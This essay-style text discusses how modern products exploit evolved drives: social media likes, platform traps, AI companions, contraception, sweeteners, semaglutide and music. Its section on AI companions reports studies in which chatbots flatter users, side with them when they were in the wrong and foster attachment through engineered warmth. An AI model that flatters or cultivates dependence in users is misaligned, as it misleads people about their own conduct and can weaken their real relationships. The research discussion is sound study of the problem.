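Approval in person is brief and usually comes from someone we know who has given us some attention. A like takes one tap and may come from anyone, and the platform adds it to a total that everybody can see. Users can still learn something about their acceptance from the total, but the people who liked the post may be no more inclined to help them in a crisis than someone who never saw it.

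Large audiences also distort comparisons. Suppose 100 people each post a photograph, and one photograph gets 1,010 likes while the other 99 get 10 each. If a feed shows photographs in proportion to their likes, the popular one makes up about half of what people see, because it has 1,010 of the 2,000 likes. The average photograph they see has about 515 likes, although 99 of the 100 people got only 10. Almost everyone will think they are unpopular, even if nobody has exaggerated anything.

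Hiding the like totals would be the nearest equivalent to putting white borders on a solar panel. Instagram tested this between 2019 and 2021, according to *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026), an article from the University of New South Wales. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said afterwards that hiding the counts had changed people's feelings and their use of the app less than the company expected, and Instagram made it optional. If he is right, the public total may matter less than critics suppose, though users could still see the likes on their own posts.

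### Posting for likes

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people post for likes in the way that rats press levers for food. A rat that has been getting food at a high rate presses faster, because each pause costs it more. In a simple version of the theory, a gap of length τ between posts has an effort cost of *C*/τ, since posting in quick succession is tiring, and a waiting cost of *R*τ, where *R* is the average rate of reward. The total cost is lowest at

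τ = √(*C*/*R*).

If likes arrive twice as fast, the best gap is about 29 per cent shorter.

The researchers fitted a model of this kind to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums (men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening). For about 70 per cent of Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. People on Instagram waited about 18 per cent less time between posts, or roughly eight hours, when their recent rate of reward was high. On the forums the difference ranged from 8 to 18 per cent. In the simple formula, a 1 per cent rise in the reward rate shortens the gap between posts by 0.5 per cent. The estimate for Instagram was 0.34 per cent.

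Likes and posting could rise together for other reasons, such as a holiday that produces a lot of good photographs. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The likes appeared to come from other participants, but the researchers chose the number at random, giving each post up to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. The gaps between posts were about 11 per cent longer in the half with fewer likes, so people responded to the likes even though nobody had actually approved of their posts, much as a gull responds to a wooden egg.

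People with many followers seemed to get less value from each like, which suggests that people get used to likes. Lindström and colleagues also accept that people post for other reasons, such as self-expression. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, studied 2,696 Twitter users and found that a model combining reward learning with habit fitted their posting better than Lindström's model did. The most frequent posters relied more on habit, posting at their usual rhythm with less regard to likes. Turner and colleagues found no relationship between people's wellbeing and either their habits or how quickly they learned from likes. So we can't infer from someone's pursuit of likes whether likes are good or bad for them.

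### Self-esteem and the size of the audience

If self-esteem measures acceptance, and feeds make people feel less accepted than they are, heavy users should have lower self-esteem. They do, but the difference is very small. *The Moderating Role of Social Network Size on Social Media Use* (Lim, Lau and Li, 2021) cites three meta-analyses that found correlations of −0.04, −0.08 and −0.09 between social media use and self-esteem. Even the strongest of these accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in self-esteem between people.

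Lim and colleagues suspected that differences in network size were hiding a stronger effect of social media use on self-esteem. They started from the idea that humans evolved to manage about 150 relationships, a figure that other researchers dispute. They asked 123 Australian students, 106 of them women, about their self-esteem, social media use and number of online friends, which averaged 1,186. Among the quarter with the smallest networks, up to 276 friends, heavier users had lower self-esteem. In each of the other three quarters, social media use was not significantly related to self-esteem.

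The finding needs repeating with a larger sample. The slope was −0.37 for the smallest networks, with a plausible range of −0.56 to −0.18, and −0.22 for the largest, with a range of −0.55 to 0.11. These ranges overlap so much that the two groups may not differ. Lim and colleagues had also used evolutionary reasoning to make two opposite predictions about large networks, either that more rivals would do more damage or that the mind would be unable to process so many. They could therefore have explained either result as a mismatch.

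Lim also co-wrote the paper with Yong, which proposes more broadly that unfamiliar social conditions, such as huge audiences and constant displays of success, specifically make people more competitive, whereas unfamiliar physical conditions, such as a lack of greenery, cause more general stress and poor health. Yong and colleagues cite evidence that publicly displayed popularity counts worsen people's mood. They acknowledge, however, that researchers have rarely studied the social and physical conditions together, although their central claim requires such studies.

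The rest of the hypothesis still needs to be tested experimentally. One proposed experiment would show people the same comparisons in either one long session or several short ones, to test whether constant exposure causes the harm. The proposal also predicts more stress for people who compare themselves with larger networks, but the data from Lim's students do not support this. It allows for responses as different as reckless trading and giving up on work, depending on whether people think they can win and feel free to stop competing. This may be right, but a theory that allows for both striving and withdrawal is easy to fit to events after they happen.

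### Paying people to leave

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform test more directly whether leaving harms them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid randomly selected Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The people who left reported slightly higher wellbeing than those who stayed, by about 0.09 standard deviations.

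In a later and much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election, with the help of researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. They offered 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

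Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy have an average effect of about 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the 61 outcomes they tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram, 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

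Taken at face value, the results suggest that the average participant does not need either platform and is very slightly better off without it. But fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited completed the study, and all of them had agreed to leave a platform for $25 a week. Anyone who would have suffered badly from leaving probably refused, so the study may have missed the people most likely to need the platform. Participants also gave up only one platform, for a few weeks, and could still contact people online through WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way.

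They also left individually, while nearly everyone they knew stayed, so the experiment shows how leaving a network affects a person but can't show what would happen if the network closed.

### A platform that users would pay to close

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They asked American college students who used TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A computer then drew a random offer, and only students who had asked for less than the offer could be selected and paid. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, since asking for too much could lose them an offer they would have accepted.

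On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to leave while everyone else stayed, and Instagram users wanted $47. These figures fell to $39 and $37 if the researchers were also offering to pay the other participating students at their university to leave. The average TikTok user was willing to pay $24 to have every participating student's account deactivated, including their own, and the average Instagram user was willing to pay $6. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid for this.

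We can work out from these answers how much the students expected to dislike being left out. Let *u*₁ be the value of using the platform when others use it, and *u*₀ the value of staying off it while they do, both measured relative to a campus without the platform. For the average TikTok user, the price of leaving while others stay gives *u*₁ − *u*₀ = 55, and the price of closing the platform gives *u*₁ = −24, so *u*₀ = −24 − 55 = −79.

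| Situation of the average user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses the platform | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including this student | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except this student | −$79 | −$53 |

Bursztyn and colleagues say a student in this position is in a *product market trap*. The student would be better off if the platform did not exist, but being the only person without it would be even worse than using it. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without their platform why they still used it, and the most common answer was fear of missing out.

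When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, the average user wanted to be paid for everyone to lose them, so the students were not simply expressing dislike of technology companies. The sample was not representative, however. Only 57 per cent of active TikTok users and 46 per cent of active Instagram users agreed to take part, and most participants were women. Asked hypothetically, 57 per cent of the Instagram users who took part preferred a world without Instagram, as did 39 per cent of those who had refused.

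The World Happiness Report (2026) presents the experiment as evidence that the platforms reduce the welfare of many young users. That may be true, but the dollar figures measure what students expected and preferred, not how they fared. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the fear of exclusion could rest partly on a misperception. Participants in Allcott's study left on their own, and on average they felt slightly better. The students may have been more dependent on their platforms than those volunteers, or being left out may harm people in ways that questions about mood don't detect. The students may also have been wrong about how bad leaving on their own would be.

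Companies can profit from this kind of trap. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy summary of their work, Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a firm can increase demand for its product by making life worse for people who don't use it. One of their examples is the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones. This gives teenagers who dread the green bubble a reason to buy an iPhone, even though it doesn't make the phone any better.

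Status goods can work in the same way. In an earlier draft, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) reported that 44 per cent of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex would prefer a world without those brands. If nobody bought luxury watches, people's status relative to one another might stay much the same, and the buyers would save money.

### Harm on trial

Under the third proposed test, a want reflects a genuine need if the person is harmed when it goes unmet. Like Wiggins's definition, and unlike the endorsement test, it correctly classifies the cases of the newborn and the hunger striker. It also seems right to count belonging as a need under this test, whereas getting a few more or fewer likes won't harm most people.

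A student, however, may attend a university where clubs announce their meetings only on Instagram and friends use it to arrange their evenings. Without an account she hears about things too late, and after a year she may be seriously lonely. She cannot make everyone else leave Instagram. She has an account in every realistic future where she avoids this harm, so she needs one by Wiggins's definition. But her want is also induced, because a company built the network and encouraged its spread for profit.

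All this can happen without the company changing anyone's tastes. UNSW describes a model in which people who dislike a platform eventually join because staying away hurts them too much socially. In an invented example of how far this can go, 20 of 100 students like a new app. It is worth $1 to the first of them, $2 to the second, and so on up to $20. The other 80 dislike it, and using it costs the first of them $1, the second $2, and so on up to $80. Staying off the app costs a student $1 for every person on it, and students join if joining costs them no more than staying off.

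The 20 students who like the app join first. Staying off now costs $20, so the 20 remaining students who dislike it least join too. That raises the cost of staying off to $40, which brings in 20 more, and so on until all 100 have joined. Eighty of them would prefer the app not to exist. They dislike it as much as they did at the start, but each now has a strong reason to want an account.

A shopkeeper threatened by a gang is in a similar position. He will come to harm unless he pays for protection, so he really does need the money, and it would be cruel to tell him that his need is artificial, even though the gang created it. The harm test gives the correct answer about both the shopkeeper and the student. But it can't separate needs from wants that somebody created for profit, as the appeal to biology was meant to do, because the same want can be both.

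How often this happens on real platforms is uncertain. Missing a party causes temporary distress, which Baumeister and Leary would not count as evidence of a need, and most of Allcott's participants evidently managed without Facebook. The student in the example needs an account only if she would be isolated without one, and few studies have followed people long enough to observe that. But the argument requires only that this can happen, and it becomes more likely as more of ordinary life moves to a single network.

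A defender of the test can reply that the student needs to belong, and that Instagram is only the current way of meeting that need. People needed company long before platforms existed, and if everyone on campus went back to noticeboards and telephone calls, she would lose nothing by closing her account. Many of the students in Bursztyn's experiment evidently thought much the same about their own campuses. On this view, the harm test works as long as we apply it to the underlying need, which no company created, rather than to whatever currently satisfies it.

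I find no fault with the first part of this reply, but it doesn't help the student this term.

Her friends are on Instagram, and she cannot switch a whole campus to noticeboards by herself. Similarly, a hungry man in a town with one shop needs what that shop sells, even though other food would do equally well. A university or a government can use the reply to decide what to change, but the individual still needs the product.

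It also leaves open how to describe the underlying need. Low status seems to harm people too. In Michael Marmot's studies of British civil servants, men in the lowest grades died of heart disease at a much higher rate than those at the top, though the grades also differed in income and upbringing. If low rank itself causes the harm, then by the harm test people at the bottom need higher status, and no change of satisfier could meet that need for everyone at once. Describing the need as one for respect, which everyone could have, would avoid this result, but the evidence of harm does not by itself favour that description.

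The reply also leaves open whether a platform satisfies the need to belong or only produces signs that it has. A person with 1,000 followers may feel accepted for years even though nobody would notice if they fell ill. The harms of isolation can take a long time to appear, and by then they may be hard to trace to any particular product.

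## AI companions and flattering chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Its replies, unlike likes on Instagram, don't come from a person. Character.AI, one of the best-known services, offers fictional characters, mentors and romantic partners, but most people who turn to AI for company use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day.

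### The signs of a friend

Friends pay attention to us, speak warmly, remember what we told them and often take our side. Chatbots can produce all of these signs of friendship at any hour. *Human 2.0* summarises a study in which Replika users said AI friends were always available and made them less lonely. They also said these friends lacked sentience, often just agreed, and could become addictive.

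The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1996 that our ancestors faced the same problem as people who need a loan. Banks lend most readily to those who need the money least, and an injured or starving forager was likewise a bad risk for anyone deciding whom to help. The best protection was a friend who would find you hard to replace. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, people evolved to look for evidence that they matter to somebody. A friend's attention was good evidence, because the friend could have spent the time on someone else.

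A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, so its attention is no evidence that any particular user matters to it. It needs no help in return and has no troubles for the user to hear about. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot* contrasts the effort people must make to care for someone with an AI's tireless performance of care, and suggests that this reliability appeals to users who have experienced emotional neglect.

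Some of these differences are disputed. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot gives no sense of being known by another person because "in the end, there's nothing there". Others think an AI system could one day have experiences, or may already have them. But even a conscious chatbot might have no stake in how a particular user's life goes.

### Agreement on demand

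*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured it in 11 leading models. One of their sources was a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Given 2,000 posts whose writers had lost the vote, the models on average said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

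The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their own lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial systems do, and another did not. People who got the flattering version were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. *Science* published a later version of the work in March 2026, with three experiments and more than 2,400 participants, according to The Next Web (2026).

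The experiment compared two chatbots, so it doesn't show that a flattering chatbot is worse than a loyal friend, who might have taken the same side. But a friend may know the other person in the quarrel and has to live with the consequences of bad advice.

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of single conversations. If people rate flattery more highly, this training will tend to produce more of it. Chatbots also seem to be getting friendlier in general. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they try to form a relationship with the user, and the scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

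### A month with a warm chatbot

Kirk and colleagues also ran the most detailed trial of how this friendliness affects people. In an openly available model, they found a pattern of internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking, meaning jokes, displays of emotion, personal stories and signs of interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern at different strengths, they made five versions that ranged from cold and formal to extremely warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 participants to these versions. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about emotional topics and others about British politics.

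People liked moderate warmth best and reacted less well to the warmest version, much as the invented bird preferred a slightly oversized egg to a gigantic one. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version people liked most.

Warmth also made chatbots seem more personalised, even when they could not draw on earlier conversations. Among participants whose chatbot lacked this memory feature, those with a warm one rated its personalisation 13 points higher out of 100 than those with a cold one did. The memory feature, which other participants had, made little difference to most of what the researchers measured.

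In the first session, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold chatbots. Ratings of the warm ones fell by only about 3 points.

Attachment grew over the same period. Each week participants reported how sad they had felt when their conversations ended, and this sadness was 6 points higher and rose faster with the warm versions. Warm versions also made people more eager to seek AI company in future. Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting was separating from liking, as it does in some addictions.

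The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Sadness at the end of a chat differs from the cue-driven wanting that Berridge studied in rats, and most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers also grouped participants by how their wanting and liking had changed.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
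| Wanting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23 per cent of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. But wanting rose in 68 per cent of participants and liking fell in 41 per cent, so about 28 per cent would show both changes even if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is more convincing. The researchers estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

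The warm versions slightly improved people's mood immediately after a conversation. After a month, however, warmth had made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. The plausible range for its effect on emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any benefit was very small. People who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

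### Strangers, diaries and other comparisons

Everyone in that trial talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show whether a chatbot's company is better than none. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested this on 296 students in their first semester at university. For two weeks, some students texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student and others with Sam, a chatbot that followed principles from research on relationships. The rest wrote a brief journal entry.

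Students who texted a fellow student became about 9 per cent less lonely, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Those who texted a chatbot named Sam did no better than those who kept a journal. Texting a fellow student may have helped partly because the two might later meet in person.

Other experiments have found that AI companions can reduce loneliness. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard found that a session with one did so about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The reductions recurred over a week of daily use, and feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect. Khazanah Research Institute suggests that such findings may matter for efforts against loneliness, which affects about one person in six worldwide.

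Both results can be right, because De Freitas and colleagues looked mainly at how people felt around the time of each session, whereas the Canadian researchers looked for a change after two weeks. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist who worked on the student trial, had earlier found that people feel connected immediately after talking to a chatbot.

Chatbots may be more useful when they encourage people to talk to one another. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes another trial by Dunn's group, in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated.

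Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes mixed results, with short-term relief for some people but more loneliness and reliance among heavy or emotionally expressive users. Participants largely chose how much to use the chatbot, so we can't tell whether heavy use made them lonely or lonely people used it more.

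### What surveys add

The same uncertainty affects the study that has attracted the most attention, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The study surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. In *Social Junk Food*, SmarterArticles (2026) wrote that confiding in other humans brings people closer to them, but that with an AI companion "the rule inverts".

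People who used chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, whether the researchers classified them by their stated purpose, their descriptions of the relationship or their actual chats. In the survey data, however, more intense use in general went with higher wellbeing. Among the 12 per cent of participants, roughly 133 people, who named companionship as their main purpose, those who confided more tended to have lower wellbeing, while among everyone else they had very slightly higher wellbeing. About half of all participants had described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". When the researchers counted these people as the companionship users instead, the link between confiding and wellbeing no longer differed significantly between the two groups.

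Unhappy people may also be more likely to seek an AI companion and have more to confide. In some of the chats in which users disclosed a lot, they mentioned suicidal thoughts or childhood trauma, which could hardly have begun with the chatbot.

A follow-up about a year later adds only a little evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier use did not directly predict later wellbeing after adjusting for initial wellbeing and current use. People who were still heavily engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, which was in turn associated with lower wellbeing. This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, so they cannot tell which came first. In addition, 63 per cent of the original participants had dropped out.

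Dunn and her colleague Dunnigan Folk surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, which better shows which changes came first. People who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who increased that use felt more isolated four months later. Increased use did not predict a significant fall in their more stable sense of social connection. The study was exploratory, and something else, such as a divorce, might have caused both changes. Still, it is evidence that emotional isolation and chatbot use may each increase the other.

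Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this attachment or addiction. *Human-AI attachment* explains that a classic attachment figure comforts someone in distress, gives them the confidence to explore and is painful to be separated from. Some users say chatbots affect them in these ways, but other researchers doubt that a concept drawn from human relationships applies to chatbots. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* concludes that the evidence does not establish dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

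*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires may confuse emotional dependence on chatbots with practical dependence. A programmer who panics when ChatGPT goes down before a deadline could score highly without feeling any affection for it.

### Needs as nutrients

The fourth proposed test defines a need as whatever reliably raises a person's measured wellbeing when they get it. The best-developed version is self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began working on in the 1970s. They hold that everyone has three basic psychological needs. *Autonomy* is the sense that one's actions are one's own, *competence* is being effective at things that matter, and *relatedness* is caring for other people and being cared for by them. Deci and Ryan compare these needs to nutrients because people do badly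 without them, whether or not they want them.

Psychologists measure satisfaction of the three needs with questionnaires. Beiwen Chen and colleagues published a widely used one in 2015, in which people rate 24 statements from 1 to 5. Each need has four statements about satisfaction and four about frustration. One statement about relatedness is "I feel that the people I care about also care about me". Chen's team gave the questionnaire to 1,051 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, people who reported more satisfaction of each need tended to have higher wellbeing, even if they had little desire to have that need satisfied.

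This is a strength of the test, because advertisers can change what people desire but would find it harder to change what makes them flourish. The test can also rule out possible needs. In 2001 Kennon Sheldon and colleagues asked students to recall their most satisfying recent events and rate how well those events met ten possible needs. Autonomy, competence, relatedness and self-esteem scored highly, while money and luxury came near the bottom.

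The test is too broad as a definition of need, since a good holiday may reliably raise wellbeing without anyone needing one. Deci and Ryan avoid this by adding that people must suffer when a need goes unmet, but their definition then depends heavily on the harm test again.

The questionnaires have a different problem because they record only whether a need *feels* met. A student whose chatbot calls every essay excellent may agree that she is good at what she does, but she won't find out whether her competence has improved until the exam. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the flattering chatbot as better although it made them less willing to repair their relationships, so choosing a product by those ratings would have meant choosing the wrong one.

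A person's sense of relatedness may never be tested. The philosopher Shelly Kagan described a businessman who dies content, believing that his wife, children and colleagues love him, when they only pretended to. He would have sincerely given a high rating to the statement about people caring for him. Most users of AI companions know that they are talking to software, so they need not be deceived in this way, but the warm feeling can still raise their relatedness scores.

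### Waiting for the long run

Supporters of measured satisfaction can answer that a false sense of being cared for will usually fail in the end. Dunn makes this point about her own field: good feelings straight after a chat are easy to test but don't show that chatbots are "great over the long term". She compares chatbots to potato chips, which a starving person should eat but which shouldn't replace better food. On this view, researchers should keep measuring satisfaction, but over years, and include health and close relationships as well as mood.

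The evidence on companions supports this reply up to a point. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, mood improved within minutes, but this had not led to better emotional health a month later. Waiting longer can therefore show that a satisfaction doesn't last. But it is slow, and a company may replace its chatbot several times before a ten-year study ends. Waiting also wouldn't help with Kagan's businessman, whose satisfaction lasted all his life.

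Others would say that if loneliness falls and stays down, the relief is real. Loneliness hurts, so ending it removes a harm. A housebound widow might talk to a companion every evening, knowing that it is a program, and feel much less lonely for the rest of her life. On this view, it would be arrogant to tell her that she is wrong about her own experience, and cruel to take the program away because it isn't a person.

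But her loneliness may also be a signal. The psychologist John Cacioppo argued that loneliness evolved, like hunger, to make people restore something they lacked. Just as McLeod distinguished hunger from the need for food, feeling lonely can be distinguished from needing company. In a second analysis, covering 70 studies, Holt-Lunstad and colleagues found in 2015 that people who felt lonely were 26 per cent more likely to die during the study period, and those who had little contact with other people were 29 per cent more likely to. A companion might reduce the first risk but not the second, and might even increase the second if the widow stops ringing her sister. Researchers have not yet followed companion users for long enough to find out.

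If such a study found no ill effects, the program would have met the widow's need by the measured-satisfaction test. Anyone who still thinks she lacked something must hold that people need to be cared for, not only to feel cared for, and ratings of how she feels can't settle whether that is true. Even if they are right, something can benefit a person without meeting the need it seems to meet. Her relief would be a good reason to let her keep the program, though she would still need someone to visit her if she went into hospital.

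## Contraception, sweeteners, fiction and appetite drugs

A chatbot that eases loneliness without providing company separates a feeling from what it evolved to secure. People also separate the two deliberately, and are often glad they did. Contraception is the clearest case, because it lets people have sex without having children.

### Fewer children, better lives

Natural selection favoured a drive for sex because ancestors who had one left more descendants. A couple on the pill satisfy that drive while preventing conception. This lowers their fitness, sometimes to zero, but may improve their welfare a good deal.

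From 1977 a programme in Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh, sent health workers door to door with contraceptives in about half of 141 villages. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that by 1982 fertility was about 15 per cent lower in those villages than in the others, and that the gap lasted until at least 1996. Women and their children in the visited villages also did better on many measures of health and prosperity. The workers provided other health services for mothers and children too, so these gains can't all be attributed to contraception.

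Li and colleagues separate the two kinds of effect in a table of mismatches, with one example for each combination.

| | Undesirable for the individual | Desirable for the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers fitness | Eating large amounts of processed sugar | Birth control, for people who don't want children |
| Raises fitness | Favouring relatives over better-qualified people in a business | Internet dating, for people with a high value as mates |

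The nepotism example is a poor fit, since the relative who gets the job presumably welcomes it and the costs fall on the firm and the other employees. An unwanted pregnancy after drinking strong modern alcohol would suit that cell better. The columns also combine two standards, because Li and colleagues count an effect as desirable if it fits either a person's wellbeing or their values. These can conflict, as when someone damages their health for a cause they believe in.

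A single mismatch can have both good and bad effects. Li and colleagues cite studies that link the pill to jealousy and to changes in the partners women prefer. Later evidence has weakened one claim of this kind. In 2018, Benedict Jones and colleagues studied 584 women and found no evidence that the pill reduces their preference for masculine faces.

### Sweetness without sugar

Artificial sweeteners provide sweetness with little or none of the energy it once signalled, much as a wooden egg gives a gull the cues of a real egg with no chick inside. The gull loses a chick as a result, but someone who has already eaten enough loses only calories they didn't need.

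In 2012 Janne de Ruyter and colleagues published a trial with 641 Dutch children, most of them of normal weight. Each child was to drink a 250-millilitre can a day for 18 months. Half the children got a sugary drink and half got one with sweeteners, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. Both groups gained weight because the children were growing, but the sugar group gained 7.37 kilograms on average and the sweetener group 6.35. About a quarter of the children stopped having the drinks before the trial ended.

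The long-term evidence is less favourable. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised people not to rely on sweeteners to control their weight, partly because studies that follow people for years link sweeteners to diabetes and heart disease. It made the advice conditional because people who are already gaining weight may be more likely to choose diet drinks. Even so, the Dutch trial shows that consumers can be better off with a product that withholds the reward a drive evolved to seek than with one that provides it.

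### Quietening an appetite

Sweeteners don't change the appetite for sweetness. A newer group of drugs reduces appetite by imitating GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. The best known is semaglutide, which the Danish company Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss.

John Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave 30 adults with obesity 12 weeks of semaglutide and 12 weeks of a placebo, in random order. At the end of each period, the researchers let them eat as much as they liked at each meal for a day. On semaglutide, the participants ate 24 per cent less, a difference of about 725 kilocalories. They also reported less hunger, fewer cravings and a weaker preference for fatty foods.

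A longer trial suggests that semaglutide's effect on craving may outlast its effect on hunger. Sean Wharton and colleagues (2023) followed 174 people who took either semaglutide or a placebo for two years. Those on the drug lost 14.8 per cent of their weight on average, compared with 2.4 per cent on the placebo. The semaglutide group reported better control of their cravings at 20 weeks, one year and two years, but their ratings of hunger and fullness differed significantly from the placebo group's only at 20 weeks. These are self-reports, and many people on semaglutide could probably tell from their side effects or weight loss that they were taking it.

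In a nine-week trial with 48 adults who had alcohol use disorder, Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) found that low doses of semaglutide reduced craving for alcohol more than a placebo did. So the drug can weaken the desire for something nobody needs, as well as the desire for food.

Semaglutide does not remove the need for food. McLeod imagined a man, Al, whose medicine made him thirsty when he had no need to drink. Someone on semaglutide may have the opposite problem and need protein without wanting to eat. Researchers scanned 140 participants in a large trial of the drug. Those on semaglutide had lost about 19 per cent of their fat and about 10 per cent of their lean mass, which includes muscle. Some loss of lean mass accompanies almost any large weight loss, but it is a good reason for doctors to check what patients eat when they no longer feel hungry.

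Many people who take these drugs describe the change as a relief from constant thoughts of food. Such a drug would appeal to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who would rather not have his craving. A food company can profit from strengthening an appetite, and a drug company can profit from weakening it. The drug may serve the customer better than the food, although both companies want repeat business.

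### Music and stories

Steven Pinker thinks music pleases people in much the same way as cheesecake, and his account of cheesecake's appeal resembled Tinbergen's finding that cues add up. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he called music "auditory cheesecake". He thinks it stimulates capacities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech, hearing emotion in a voice and picking out sounds from a noisy background. In his view, music itself did not evolve because it helped people survive.

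The French anthropologist Dan Sperber describes such cases more generally by distinguishing the *proper domain* of a mental capacity, which is whatever it evolved to deal with, from its *actual domain*, which is everything that sets it off. The proper domain of face recognition is real human faces, but its actual domain also includes portraits, masks and cartoons. People evolved to be curious about what their neighbours think and want, and novels can arouse the same curiosity about invented characters. Sperber points out that much of culture consists of things people have made to fit actual domains. Novelists revise their chapters to hold readers' social curiosity, much as soft-drink companies design their drinks to appeal to the taste for sugar.

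Some researchers disagree with Pinker's account of music. In 2021 Patrick Savage and colleagues argued that musicality evolved because it helps people form bonds, and Samuel Mehr and colleagues argued that it evolved to send reliable signals, for instance when a parent sings to a baby. Pinker allows that fiction may be useful, because it lets readers explore situations they have not yet faced.

Whatever its origin, music is probably not something everyone needs. In 2014 Ernest Mas-Herrero and colleagues described healthy people who get no pleasure from music, although they recognise the emotions in it and enjoy winning money as much as other people do. Nothing suggests that this harms them. Other people's lives would be much worse without music, and that seems reason enough to value it.

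### What a drive is for

Under the fifth proposed test, a want is genuine if satisfying it serves what the underlying drive evolved to do. This fits the animal cases well. A gull's urge to sit on eggs evolved because sitting on eggs hatches chicks, and a wooden egg never hatches. The test also seems to base the distinction on a fact about the past, which advertisers can't change.

The usual way to make this precise is with *selected effects*. A trait's selected effect is the effect for which natural selection kept it, and on this account that is the trait's function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon, in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, criticise the account but acknowledge that it is the most widely accepted of those that define function by a trait's history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped hearts to spread, so only the pumping is their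 function. A trait can have a function that it seldom performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, for example, but most never do.

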